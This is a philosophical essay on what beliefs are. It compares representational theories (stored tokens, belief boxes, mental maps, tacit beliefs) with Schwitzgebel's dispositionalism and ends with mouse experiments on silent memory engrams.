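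A representational theory also has to explain what makes Otto's token mean that it is snowing. Stich considers sorting tokens either by their causal role in a person's thinking and behaviour or by their content. He reports that Fodor took the two methods to give nearly the same results. If so, a token's causal role largely determines whether it satisfies both clauses of the analysis. Stich thinks the two methods give different results, at least if the causal role includes only links to what a person perceives, thinks and does. The arthritis example seems to support him, because the two men's tokens have the same role in this narrow sense but different contents.

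### The belief box

Philosophers often say that someone who believes a proposition has a sentence expressing it in her "belief box". Stephen Schiffer introduced the phrase in 1981, and Fodor did much to develop it. The box is a metaphor, and Aydede treats the phrase as a blanket term for whatever role belief sentences turn out to have. For example, perception might typically produce these sentences, and they might combine with desires to produce further sentences or actions.

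Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) explain in *Against dispositionalism* that the belief box metaphor was meant to separate the attitude from the representation. Anyone who can believe that tigers have stripes can also doubt it, hope for it or deny it. This makes sense if the same type of sentence can go into different boxes, meaning that a person can stand in different relations to it. The metaphor implies nothing about storage, so the tokens might be scattered all over the brain and still all be in the belief box. Mandelbaum and Ballarini likewise say in their Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry that the box marks only the difference in function between believing something and, say, imagining it.

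The metaphor can also mislead about the order of explanation. For a sentence to be in the robot's belief box just *is* for it to have a certain role, which includes guiding what the robot does. The box therefore can't explain why the robot's water sentence has that role, in the way that being in a refrigerator explains why leftovers stay cold. An engineer who labels part of a robot's memory "beliefs" doesn't thereby give the robot beliefs, because the label doesn't give the sentences stored there that role.

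### Stich's two formulations

Stich usually distinguishes a belief from its object, as Brown does. He presents the mental sentence theory as the hypothesis that belief is a relation between a person and a sentence token in the person's brain, with the token as the object. He suggests that a defender of the theory should treat calling a belief true as shorthand for saying that its object is true.

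Two chapters later in the same book, in *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich writes that beliefs, according to these theories, "are sentence tokens". He adds that, "a bit more precisely", to have a belief is to have a token inscribed in the brain so that it has the causal interactions appropriate to beliefs. The second statement is more precise, but it also changes the subject, from the tokens to the condition of the believer who has them. The two statements can both be true only if "belief" names the token in the first and "to have a belief" means to be in the state of having that token inscribed in the second.

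Stich then revises the theory to fit everyday psychology, which he thinks does not imply that there are sentences in the head. He says people ordinarily take beliefs to be complex internal states whose components, such as the concept of water, can recur in other beliefs and in the desire for a glass of water. In the same paragraph, he concludes that a belief is a relation between a subject and such a state. He therefore treats the belief first as the internal state and then as a relation to it. Little in his argument depends on this difference, but it would matter to anyone asking where a belief is or how many beliefs there are.

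Even "a belief is a relation" is imprecise, because all believers stand in the same relation to the tokens they have stored, just as all landlords stand in the same relation to their tenants. Kai's belief state is Kai's state of standing in that relation to a token with a particular meaning.

### Representing by being in a condition

So far the token has been something like a sentence on a screen, which a system can add, move or delete. Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) suggests a different picture. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, an organism represents p if and only if it contains a subsystem that is in state A and whose function is to enter A only if p is true.

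The encyclopedia's example is a marine bacterium whose internal magnets line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north tends downward, so a bacterium that swims toward it moves away from the oxygen-rich surface water, which is toxic to it. We might say that the magnetic system has the function of indicating the direction of oxygen-poor water. A system can fail to perform its function, so this one can misrepresent. If someone moved a northern bacterium to the southern hemisphere, where magnetic north tends upward, its magnets would lead it toward the toxic water.

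The token and the state are more closely connected on this view, as a car's low-fuel lamp shows. The lamp's being lit represents that the tank is nearly empty. The lamp alone can't be the token for this, because the same lamp is there when the tank is full. As soon as the lamp is lit, the car is in the state of representing that the fuel is low. The car doesn't also have to retrieve the token or put it in the right box.

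Being lit is still not quite the same as representing low fuel, because the first is a condition of the lamp and the second is a condition of the car. If the car had two lamps and one failed, it would still represent the fuel as low. If Marcus is right that token states do not exist, the only particulars would be the lamp, the car and so on, and we would have to read "there is a representation r" as saying that some part of the believer is in a condition that means that p.

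Dretske also distinguishes representing from believing. He suggests that to have beliefs, an organism needs an integrated set of these systems, acquired partly through associative learning and available to guide its behaviour. A bacterium with a built-in magnet has no such set, so it represents the direction of safe water without believing anything about it. In terms of the Field–Fodor analysis, it satisfies something like (b) but not (a). Dretske thinks that exactly how rich the set must be is a question of terminology, not a deep question about what exists.

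The basic account doesn't require representations to have parts. The encyclopedia describes an organism with one system that enters state alpha when P is true and a separate system that enters state beta when P and Q are both true. Alpha and beta need not have anything in common inside the organism. Fodor argued that human thought cannot be like this, because anyone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. We should expect this if both thoughts are built from the same parts in a different order. Reusable parts would also explain how people can think indefinitely many new things, such as that elephants despise bowling. Fodor concluded that we think in something like sentences, but maps also have parts that we can rearrange.

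### One map, many beliefs

Suppose that a woman's beliefs about an island depend on an internal map with five landmarks. Five landmarks make ten pairs, so the map represents ten distances. If she believes whatever she can easily read off the map, which is disputed, then she has at least ten beliefs about distances but only one map.

The token for her belief about how far the mountain is from the oasis can't be the map's mark for the mountain alone, because that mark also helps to represent the mountain's distance from the harbour, the village and the well. We could count each pair of marks as a token, but then the ten tokens would overlap, and erasing the mountain would destroy four of them. Alternatively, we could count the whole map as a single token and loosen (b) so that p need only be part of what r represents. A surgeon could remove her belief about that one distance from a list of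 ten sentences by deleting a sentence, but on either view of the map there is no separate item to delete.

The difference also affects how beliefs change. If the woman learns that the mountain is farther north than she thought and moves its mark on the map, its distances from the other landmarks change at the same time. If she stored sentences instead, she might replace "the mountain is 15 km north of the river" with "the mountain is 20 km north of the river" and leave every other sentence as it was. She would then have to infer the consequences one by one. We don't seem to make all these inferences when we learn such things, so the encyclopedia counts the simultaneous updating as a possible advantage of maps.

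Inconsistent beliefs are hard to represent on a map, though. The philosopher David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Nobody can draw all three claims on one map. A list of sentences can easily contain them, but someone who thinks beliefs are like maps must suppose that Lewis had several maps and explain how they were related. It is also hard to leave details open on a map. The sentence "There are some lakes east of the mountain" doesn't specify the number or shape of the lakes, but somebody who draws lakes on a map usually has to draw a particular number in particular places.

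I suspect that people use both formats, and some philosophers favour a mixed view. But even if only some human beliefs depend on maps, we can't count a person's beliefs by counting her tokens or assume that every belief has its own token.

### What fixes the belief relation

On the Field–Fodor analysis, a believer stands in the belief relation to a token, but the analysis doesn't specify what that relation is. The encyclopedia's description of the belief-like role has a similar gap, because it appeals to uses of a representation that we regard as characteristic of belief without specifying what those uses are. One way to identify them is to collect common-sense platitudes about belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum prefer to draw on psychology. They propose that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and that the laws by which people acquire, store and change beliefs determine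 what those relations are. They call this view psychofunctionalism.

Some of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's evidence concerns the structure of the representations. People sorting playing cards are faster and make fewer mistakes when asked to pick out the spades and clubs than when asked to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. If propositions are sets of possible worlds, the two groups arguably believe the same proposition about what they have to do. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explain the difference by the form of the representation. Someone given the negative instruction will probably still see a spade as a spade, and must then translate that into "not a diamond and not a heart".

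In another experiment, on inference, people read a sentence such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", and then the experimenters flash a 3 too briefly for them to notice. This makes them quicker to respond to an 8, but the effect does not occur in reverse, when an 8 is flashed before a 3. If people had merely associated 3 with 8, we might expect the effect in both directions. The result suggests that the process is sensitive to the "if … then" form of the sentence, though the effect is a small one to base a theory of inference on.

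Their main example of a law about changing beliefs comes from dissonance theory, which says that information against a person's beliefs causes her discomfort, and that she will try to relieve it in the easiest way available. In a 1959 study by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith, people spent time on a boring, pointless task that involved turning knobs. The experimenters then paid some of them $20 and others $1 to tell people waiting to take part that the task had been fun. Afterwards, those who had received $1 said they liked the task more than those who had received $20 did.

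According to dissonance theory, $20 was a good enough reason to tell a small lie, but $1 was not. The people paid $1 therefore had evidence that they had done something bad, which conflicted with their belief that they were good people. They resolved the conflict by coming to believe that the task had been fun, which meant they had not really lied. This reasoning need not be conscious. People who choose between two albums they had ranked almost equally tend to rank the chosen one higher afterwards, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum report that this happens even in people with amnesia who can't form new explicit memories.

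Other laws on their list are that people acquire beliefs automatically (perhaps merely by considering a claim, though this is controversial), that beliefs grow stronger over time if left alone, and that a belief becomes more accessible the more often it is activated. Much of this comes from older social psychology, and the list will have to change if some of the findings turn out to be wrong. Such changes wouldn't count against psychofunctionalism itself, because its defenders expect to learn what belief is from experiments.

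Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, much like Stich, sometimes treat beliefs as tokens and sometimes as states. They define beliefs as relations to representations, but they also write that beliefs are "concrete particulars with causal powers". A relation is not a concrete particular, so the particulars must be the tokens. Their laws are mixed too, as the law about the person with $1 is most naturally about belief states, since she feels uncomfortable because of what she believes. The law about accessibility is most naturally about tokens. If Kai has two copies of the snail fact, one may be easy to retrieve and the other hard, though Kai has only one belief state.

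It is not clear how many of these laws a believer must obey. Suppose the robot uses its water sentence perfectly in inference and planning. When it gets good evidence that water has some other formula, it deletes the sentence without discomfort and without trying to explain the evidence away. If the laws of dissonance are part of what makes something a belief, the robot has no beliefs, which would be a strange result, since it responded reasonably to the evidence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could reply that those laws describe human believers and that only some laws are essential. Their best candidate for an essential feature is that beliefs combine freely with one another in inference, and the robot's water sentence does that.

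## Belief without a stored token

A house with a tankless heater is hot-water ready all day, even though it contains no hot water until someone opens a tap. Schwitzgebel's own comparison uses an ordinary heater with a tank. Extending it to a tankless heater raises the question of whether Kai could similarly believe that garden snails are hermaphrodites if no token in Kai's head had that content.

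A house with a tank of water at 60 degrees and a tap that mixes in cold is a halfway case. It can supply water at 38, 39 or 40.5 degrees without a separate tank for each. A believer might similarly store a few contents and produce others from them when she needs them. Representationalists who accept tacit beliefs hold something like this. Dispositionalists think a believer could be like the tankless house, because what she has stored doesn't matter as long as she has the right dispositions.

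### Cynthia's beer

In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2025) opposes what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, which he associates with Fodor and Mandelbaum. The first of its four theses, Presence, is that in standard cases someone who believes that P has a representation with the content P somewhere in her mind. Discreteness is the thesis that this representation is almost always either fully present or absent. According to Kinematics, beliefs and desires interact causally to produce rational actions because of their contents, or because of something in the mind's architecture that goes with those contents, and rational inferences come about in a similar way. Specificity adds that each action results from the activation of particular beliefs and desires rather than closely related ones.

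Schwitzgebel's example is Cynthia, who believes that there are a few beers in her fridge. Presumably she also believes that there are fewer than 100 bottles in it, fewer than 101, and fewer than 16,423,300.6. She would agree to any of these if asked, and would be surprised to learn that one was false. So she seems to have infinitely many beliefs about her beer, and she can't have a separate stored token for each.

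Cynthia has a huge number of beliefs about the beer even without this use of numbers, which may look like a trick. She believes that there are at least three Lucky Lagers in the fridge door, that there are at least three cheap beers in the kitchen, and that there are about four bottled beers in the usual place. Suppose that beliefs like these vary in nine respects, such as location, price, brand and container, and that Cynthia accepts ten descriptions in each respect. (The descriptions have to be compatible, but that is easy, since beer in the fridge door is also in the fridge, in the kitchen and in the house.) That gives 10⁹ combinations, or a billion beliefs. If Cynthia stored just 1% of them, she would need ten million tokens for four bottles of beer. Schwitzgebel made these figures up, but even with only five descriptions in each respect, there would be about two million beliefs, and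 storing 1% of them would take nearly 20,000 tokens.

Several representationalists noticed the problem between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. Schwitzgebel lists Field, Lycan, Crimmins and Manfredi, and says that some of them saw it as a discovery rather than a difficulty. The usual answer is to distinguish core beliefs, whose contents the believer has stored, from tacit beliefs, whose contents she can quickly derive from what she has stored. Cynthia's core belief might be that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door. She also knows that Lucky Lager is a cheap beer and that whatever is in the fridge door is in the fridge. She can quickly conclude that there are a few bottles of cheap beer in the fridge, and that there are fewer than five, six or 101 bottles of Lucky Lager in the door.

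This answer keeps the number of tokens manageable, but it gives up most of Presence. If nearly all of Cynthia's beliefs are tacit, then the "standard" case, in which she has a token with exactly the content she believes, is rare. The representationalist can revise the thesis to say that someone who believes that P has a stored representation from which P can be swiftly derived. One token can then support many beliefs, as one map of an island supported ten beliefs about distances.

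### Contents that follow too easily

Schwitzgebel objects that the revised thesis attributes to people beliefs they don't have. A number is divisible by 3 if and only if the sum of its digits is. The digits of 112 add up to 4, so 112 is not divisible by 3. People who know the rule can work this out in a second or two, so on the revised thesis they already believe it before they add up the digits. But most of them have no opinion about 112 until they do the sum. Before then, they are disposed to believe that it isn't divisible by 3, but they don't yet believe it.

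A representationalist could tighten the thesis by requiring, in addition to the quick inference, that a person with a tacit belief already be disposed to act and react as if she had the content stored. Cynthia meets this requirement, because she would be astonished to find 101 bottles in her fridge and she plans her shopping as if there were fewer. Somebody who had never thought about 112 does not meet it, because she would not be astonished to hear that 112 was divisible by 3, though she might check. The tighter thesis gives the right result in both cases, but only by appealing to dispositions. The representationalist would in effect be a dispositionalist about nearly all of Cynthia's beliefs, and would disagree with Schwitzgebel only about the core beliefs and about what explains the dispositions.

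Another of Schwitzgebel's objections concerns people with inconsistent beliefs. Suppose a man has stored both P and its negation. In standard logic, he can prove in a few steps that the moon is made of cheese, by supposing that it isn't, noticing that he is committed to a contradiction, and rejecting the supposition. If a content follows swiftly whenever it has a short proof, he tacitly believes everything. Schwitzgebel says only that this "arguably" follows, and it is probably his weakest objection. A representationalist can say that only the inferences people are apt to make matter. David Lewis had inconsistent beliefs about Nassau Street and the railroad, but he didn't infer from them that the moon is made of cheese. If his beliefs were in separate fragments, he may never have used the inconsistent ones together in a single inference.

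The objection about evidence is more serious. Perhaps Cynthia has stored the content that there is beer in the fridge, and her belief about Lucky Lager is tacit. Perhaps it is the other way round, or she has stored both, or both follow from something else. We don't distinguish between these possibilities when we say what Cynthia believes, and Schwitzgebel doubts that experimenters could distinguish between them either.

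In an earlier paper, Schwitzgebel asked rhetorically whether someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than 127. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum treat this as an empirical question. Making an inference normally takes longer than activating a stored representation, so a person who has stored only the content that there are eight planets should take longer to judge that there are fewer than 127. They admit that a reaction time by itself proves little. Someone may take longer to recall an old password than to decide whether the universe contains more atoms than there have been Presidents Bush, although she has surely never stored an answer to the second question.

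Anyone who couldn't open the boiler cupboard would have a similar problem telling whether the hot water was stored or heated on demand. She might time how long the shower takes to run hot, because a tankless heater needs a few seconds to fire up, but hot water from a full tank at the far end of the house would also take time to arrive. Schwitzgebel grants that response times might be a start, but he expects it would be hard to separate out other influences, such as the time it takes to process the words.

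Experimenters could control for wording by having two groups learn different sentences about an invented solar system, "It has eight planets" and "It has more than seven planets and fewer than nine". A week later, they would ask both groups both questions. Each question would be equally hard for both groups to read, so a difference between the groups would have to come from what they had learned. But that difference might show only which sentence people remembered reading. It would not tell us what Cynthia stored when she put the bottles in the fridge, since she read no sentence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite no experiment that would settle her case. The distinction between core and tacit beliefs may be testable in principle, but at present nobody can say which of Cynthia's beliefs are core and which are tacit.

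### A chess program and a tax lawyer

A tacit belief still has to follow from stored contents, but in Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program, even those seem to be missing. The program tends to bring its queen out early, and someone who often plays against it might say that it thinks it should. The remark helps her predict the program's moves, but the program contains no statement that it should get its queen out early. The tendency is a by-product of other computations it does when it compares positions.

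The program brings its queen out early without ever working out that it should, whereas Cynthia can easily work out that her fridge contains fewer than 101 bottles. An interpretationist, who thinks that a system has a belief if attributing it makes good sense of the system's behaviour, can accept the remark as literally true. A representationalist can say that the program has a habit, not a belief. That seems right, because the program does so little else with the supposed belief. It doesn't recommend the early queen to other players or reconsider after repeatedly losing the queen, as a human player with that belief probably would.

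It is harder to say this about Rudolfo, an imaginary alien in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He arrives by spacecraft, settles in the United States, and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. He behaves like a normal human being and would do so in other circumstances too. We would naturally say he believes that a field goal is worth three points and that the 1040, the main American income tax form, is normally due on April 15. Yet we know almost nothing about what is inside him. He may lack internal representations of the right sort, or even a real brain.

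One could draw two lessons from Rudolfo. The bolder is that a creature could have beliefs with no tokens at all. The more cautious, which the encyclopedia also mentions, is that representations matter to belief only because they produce the pattern in what he does and would do, even if nothing could behave like him without human-like representations. Someone could accept the cautious lesson and still expect Rudolfo to have many tokens.

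Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism*, also imagines an alien, Alpha-1, who goes to the fridge when they want a beer, thinks "there's beer in the fridge, yes!" in inner speech, and feels surprise if there is none. He concludes that Alpha-1 believes there is beer in the fridge, whatever their internal architecture. He calls the general position "superficialism" and counts conscious experiences and patterns of reasoning as part of the surface.

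A representationalist might reply that appearances can mislead about what something is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum mention Schwitzgebel's example of creatures on another planet that look and act exactly like cats but have different DNA and a different evolutionary history. These creatures are cats on a superficial view of cats but not on a deep one, and perhaps Rudolfo is a believer only in the way that they are cats. Whether this is plausible depends on what we want to use the word "belief" for. Someone who hires Rudolfo to do her taxes wants to know whether he has the deadline right, and she would not normally ask what is inside him.

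### Believing as being disposed

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) says that something has a disposition if it would enter, or would be likely to enter, a certain state under certain conditions. Salt, for example, is disposed to dissolve because it is apt to do so in water. Some traits consist of many dispositions. A hot-tempered man is disposed to get angry at small provocations, to feel frustrated quickly when he doesn't get his way, and to cool off slowly after a fight. Schwitzgebel calls such a cluster a "dispositional stereotype". He thinks that being hot-tempered is nothing more than matching that stereotype, and that believing that P is likewise just matching the stereotype for believing that P, to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects.

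In Cynthia's case, the stereotype includes dispositions to act, such as going to the fridge if she wants a beer and offering one to a thirsty guest. It also includes dispositions to feel, such as being surprised if the beer is gone, and dispositions to think, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient for belief. Someone may feel sure when she says a sentence to herself and still not believe it, because she doesn't understand it or is deceiving herself. Smithies disagrees in *Belief as a Feeling of Conviction* and holds that a disposition to feel convinced of something is enough for believing it.

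The dispositions to feel and think help with two standard objections to older versions of dispositionalism. One, which goes back to Roderick Chisholm, is that how a person acts on a belief depends on her other beliefs and desires. Someone who believes it will rain will take an umbrella only if she also thinks umbrellas keep the rain off and doesn't want to get wet. A theory that aimed to translate all talk of belief into talk of behaviour would therefore have to mention beliefs and desires in the translation. Schwitzgebel aims only to say when a person has a particular belief, and he is willing to mention her other beliefs in doing so.

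The other standard objection is that a belief may have little effect on behaviour. A Muscovite in 1937 might believe that Stalin's purges are wrong and keep quiet about it. Schwitzgebel replies that dispositions hold only if other things are equal. Joe, who is stingy with his beer, may deny that he has any, but he still thinks "there is beer in my fridge" and would be upset to find it missing. His wish to keep the beer excuses his failure to offer it. Schwitzgebel also discusses Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", imaginary creatures that can't act on their beliefs about the weather but can still feel surprised when it rains.

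Gilbert Ryle, the twentieth-century philosopher whose account inspired this one, may have had a similar idea. He wrote that someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will tell people so, and is also "prone to skate warily, to shudder, to dwell in imagination on possible disasters". Other people can't observe what someone imagines, so Ryle's list includes more than outward behaviour, despite his reputation as a behaviourist.

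A person can also match the stereotype for a belief only partly. Schwitzgebel imagines Geraldine, whose teenage son Adam smokes marijuana. She sincerely denies it to her friends and defends him to her husband, yet she feels suspicious when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes, and in some moods she would admit it to her therapist. She is quite sure in some situations that he smokes and quite sure in others that he doesn't, which is different from being 60% confident that he does. Schwitzgebel says that she is in between believing and not believing that he smokes, and that once we have described her dispositions there is nothing left to discover about what she "really" believes.

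This challenges Discreteness, because if believing required a token that was either present or absent, there would seem to be something left to discover about Geraldine. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say there is. On their view, she has both the belief that Adam smokes and the belief that he doesn't, probably in different fragments, and different situations activate different ones. They add that dissonance theory explains why Geraldine deplores the parenting of a friend whose daughter takes drugs. The thought of drugs activates both her beliefs about Adam, the conflict makes her uncomfortable, and she relieves the discomfort by being hard on her friend. This is a good explanation of how such a mother might behave, but Geraldine is fictional, so her behaviour is hardly evidence for the theory. A dispositionalist could also accept that she has both tokens but deny that this settles what she believes.

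Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, come close to that position while defending representationalism. They discuss someone who slowly forgets that an old friend's name is Konstantin. Twenty years after university, he can recall the name only with effort, and after another twenty he can perhaps pick it out of a list. They say that he still has the representation but can't easily reach it, and that we should not take having a representation to settle what a person "really" believes. On their account, a token can be present or absent while it remains vague whether the person believes. This answers Schwitzgebel's challenge, but only by separating the belief state from the presence of the token.

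### Whether dispositions are enough

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main objection is that dispositions don't cause actions by themselves. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and a disposition to go to the fridge doesn't move Cynthia until some mental event triggers it. They think this event is the activation of a representation. A dispositionalist could say that the real cause is whatever underlies the disposition, as the structure of the glass underlies its fragility. But Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that no single kind of brain state underlies a given belief in everyone who has it, and that the best psychological candidates are representations. Schwitzgebel can't easily say that beliefs cause nothing, because he thinks they serve as premises in inferences, and if Cynthia infers one belief from another, the belief she starts from helps to cause the one she infers.

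If Mellor is right that causes are primarily facts, the dispositionalist can say that "Cynthia went to the fridge because she believed that there was beer in it" is true even if no item in her head is the belief. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum might reply that this isn't enough, because they want beliefs to be part of the mechanism that produces behaviour. They allow that Barack Obama's conscientiousness helps us understand why he has no credit card debt, but they deny that it is part of that mechanism. Schwitzgebel can accept the comparison, since he thinks that beliefs are like character traits. A plumber who wants to know why the shower is hot will learn little from hearing that the house is hot-water ready and will look for the burner, but finding it won't show him that the readiness is the same thing as the burner.

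They also object that dispositionalism doesn't explain why people have the dispositions they do. In the card-sorting experiment, a dispositionalist can include slow sorting in the stereotype for believing that one must pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, but she still has to explain where that disposition comes from. Schwitzgebel can answer that his account leaves this to psychologists, who may find that the disposition comes from stored representations. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* he says that this can partly reconcile the two views.

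Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reject the offer. They think that what a thing is depends on what best explains its behavior, so if representations explain the regularities about belief, beliefs are representational. This reasoning works for cats, since we learned what cats are partly by learning what makes them look and act as they do. It works less well for hot tempers. If a neurologist found that hot-tempered people had an overactive gland, a man with a normal gland who flew into a rage every day would still be hot-tempered. Much of the dispute depends on whether belief is more like being a cat or having a hot temper.

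They also object that beliefs can be true or false and dispositions can't. This objection is much weaker if David Hunter is right that, on any theory, a state of believing is neither true nor false. Cynthia's disposition to go to the fridge isn't true, and neither is her state of believing that there is beer in it. What she believes is true, and a dispositionalist can say so too. The dispositionalist still has to explain why a particular set of dispositions goes with that proposition and not another, and saying that they are the dispositions of someone who believes it explains little.

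Moore and Botterill accept that beliefs cause feelings and thoughts as well as actions, but they deny that most beliefs have a stereotype. Socrates believed that the cup contained hemlock and drank it, while most people with that belief would put the cup down. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may go back to sleep or leap out of bed to get the children to school, and on a battlefield she might do something else entirely. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena has hardly any regular effect on what people do outside quizzes. They think that a favourite example, the belief that there is beer in the fridge, seems to have a stereotype only because so many people like beer. They compare defining a belief by its typical effects to defining the distance between two places by how long it takes to travel between them by various means.

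Schwitzgebel never meant anyone to write out a stereotype in full. He says that people are apt to associate certain dispositions even with a belief nobody has considered before, such as the belief that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard. The Napoleon example also looks like less of a problem once we include dispositions to think and feel. Largely regardless of what she wants, a woman who believes that Napoleon died on St Helena will conclude that he died on an island and be puzzled by a plaque in Paris marking the room where he died.

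The objection is right that we seem to need the content of a belief to predict the believer's dispositions. We can easily say what someone who believes the bowling ball is filled with custard would do if she were hungry, or if Ed invited her to bowl, and it is hard to see how we could do this without using the content of her belief. But this doesn't show that she has a token with that content, since we could make the same predictions about Rudolfo without looking inside him.

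Schwitzgebel has a further reason for doubting that ordinary contents match stored tokens. According to the abstract of *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (Schwitzgebel 2023), representationalists face a "Problem of Causal Specification", the problem of saying which representations play the relevant causal role in a given action. When Cynthia walks to the fridge, the token guiding her might be about beer in the fridge or about Lucky Lager in the door. If Specificity is true, there is normally a fact about which token it is. Schwitzgebel suspects that the workings of the mind are far more complicated than either possibility, and compares them to the nearly uninterpretable insides of deep learning systems. He admits that this is a bet about the brain, and he could be wrong about it and still be a superficialist.

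He presents representationalists with a dilemma. If they count any system with the right dispositions as storing the content, however it works, they are dispositionalists who use misleading language. If they insist on a specific architecture, they risk being proved wrong by the evidence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would presumably accept that risk, since they think a theory of belief should be experimentally testable.

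Some of the disagreement may be about the word "belief". The dissertation *How Beliefs are like Colors* distinguishes the attitudes of belief that people ordinarily attribute to each other from the cognitive states of belief that some scientists posit. Schwitzgebel could be right about the first and Mandelbaum about the second. In the comments under his 2022 piece, Schwitzgebel agrees there is a choice of terminology to make, but wishes representationalists wouldn't call their states "belief". He also concedes that if Mandelbaum's account of cognitive architecture turned out to be perfect, there would be stronger scientific reasons to use the word as Mandelbaum does.

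Moore and Botterill's paper clearly uses "belief" in both senses. They write, "Beliefs are not attitudes, they are information," and argue from this that how someone acts depends on what else is going on in her mind. This is true of stored information, which does nothing until somebody uses it, but less obviously true of believing, which already includes being ready to use that information.

### What each way of speaking assumes

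If "belief" means a stored token, then by definition a creature without stored tokens has no beliefs. Suppose surgeons open Rudolfo's head and find nothing with the content that the 1040 is normally due on April 15. On this usage, he has no such belief, even though he has never missed the deadline. A dispositionalist also can't state her theory in these terms, since nobody thinks a stored token is a set of dispositions to act. So anyone who uses the word this way has already assumed that representationalism, or something close to it, is true.

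Even representationalists can't always use "belief" to mean a stored token. Cynthia's tacit belief that there are fewer than 101 bottles in her fridge can't be a token with that content, because she has none. It can't be her token about four bottles of Lucky Lager either, because that token has a different content and may underlie millions of other beliefs. A representationalist who says that she has the tacit belief must mean that she is in a certain state and that a core token helps to explain why.

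If "belief" means the state of believing, these theories give different accounts of what Cynthia's being in that state consists in, and none is true or false by definition. Representationalists say that she has a suitable token, or can quickly get to the content from one. Dispositionalists say that she would act, feel and think in certain ways. In *Beliefs as Self-Verifying Fictions*, Mendelovici notes that we can't tell by looking inward whether our standing beliefs are there when we aren't thinking of them, just as we can't tell by opening the fridge whether the light was on beforehand. She proposes that we have the contents of such beliefs because we ascribe them to ourselves, and that the thing that has the content may be the whole person. She too says that belief states are states of subjects, and adds that some item inside the subject may be why the subject is in one.

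The phrase "the state of believing" is neutral about whether a representation is stored. Schwitzgebel's definition requires a stored representation, so, like the token reading, it would exclude Rudolfo if he turned out to have none. Schwitzgebel is a dispositionalist, but he gives this definition in the part of his encyclopedia article that explains representationalism, a view he goes on to question. "Hot-water ready" is a better model for the neutral sense, because someone can say it of a house before finding out whether there is a tank.

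## Stored information that is not believed

Suppose a house has a full 150-litre tank of water at 60 degrees, but a plumber has shut the valve on the tank's outlet pipe. Every tap runs cold, so the house is not hot-water ready, even though it has hot water stored. This is the reverse of the tankless house, which is ready with nothing stored. Schwitzgebel's comparison doesn't include such a valve, but adding one raises the question of whether Kai could have the snail fact stored and still not believe it.

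Stich's imaginary man with *The Decline and Fall* on a screen in his head stores plenty that he doesn't believe. Human memory has some real cases that look similar. A witness may tell the police that she remembers nothing more about a robbery. Frise (2018), in *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs*, notes that if the police ask her to picture the scene, or to go through the events in a different order, she may recall a good deal that had seemed lost. She may have had the information all along and lacked the right prompt, or she may have worked some of it out afresh. Nobody can check by looking inside her head, though experimenters can come closer to doing that with mice.

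### Fear under blue light

In 2015, Susumu Tonegawa's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported an experiment on mice with amnesia. The researchers had altered the mice so that certain cells in the dentate gyrus would start to make a protein that responds to blue light if they were active during a chosen period. The dentate gyrus is part of the hippocampus, which is important for remembering places and events. During the chosen period, the researchers put each mouse in a chamber and gave it electric shocks to the feet. Afterwards, they could use light to switch on the cells that had been active while the mouse learned about the chamber.

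Right after the training, the researchers injected some of the mice with anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. Brains seem to need new proteins to make a fresh memory last, so the drug causes amnesia for what an animal has just learned. The other mice received salt water. The next day, the researchers put all the mice back in the chamber. The salt-water mice froze, as frightened mice do, but the drugged mice froze much less (p < 0.005).

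A day later, each mouse spent twelve minutes in a different chamber, with the blue light off for two three-minute periods and on for the other two. Both groups froze only while the light was on, and the drugged mice froze as much as the others. On the third day, back in the training chamber without the light, the drugged mice again showed little fear, so the light had not cured their amnesia.

To check that blue light in the brain does not itself frighten mice, the researchers labelled cells in eight more mice that had explored the chamber without getting a shock. Four got the drug and four got salt water, and none of the eight froze when the light came on.

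The researchers also found that the labelled cells in the salt-water mice had stronger connections than their neighbours and more spines, the tiny outgrowths where a cell receives signals. In the drugged mice, the labelled cells had neither advantage. But in both groups, the labelled cells were more likely to connect to labelled cells in the next region of the hippocampus than to unlabelled ones. The researchers suggested that this pattern of connections stores the memory, and that strengthening the connections lets ordinary cues, such as the sight of the chamber, reach it. If they are right, the drug left the memory stored but stopped ordinary cues from reaching it.

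Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues (2017) continued the work in the same laboratory in *Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia*. An engram is the lasting change in the brain that holds a memory. A silent engram is one that researchers can activate with light but that natural cues do not activate. In drugged mice, light brought the fear back two, five and eight days after training. The groups were small, at 8 to 12 mice each. Light at 25% of the laser's power made only the mice given salt water freeze, while light at 50% and 75% made both groups freeze.

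Roy and colleagues then used a toxin to block particular connections. When they blocked the ones leading into the dentate gyrus, light on the labelled cells still made the mice freeze. When they blocked the ones leading out to the next region, the light did not make the mice freeze, whether or not they had received the drug. The researchers also made labelled cells in drugged mice produce extra amounts of an enzyme that promotes the growth of spines, and these mice recovered their fear of the training chamber without any light.

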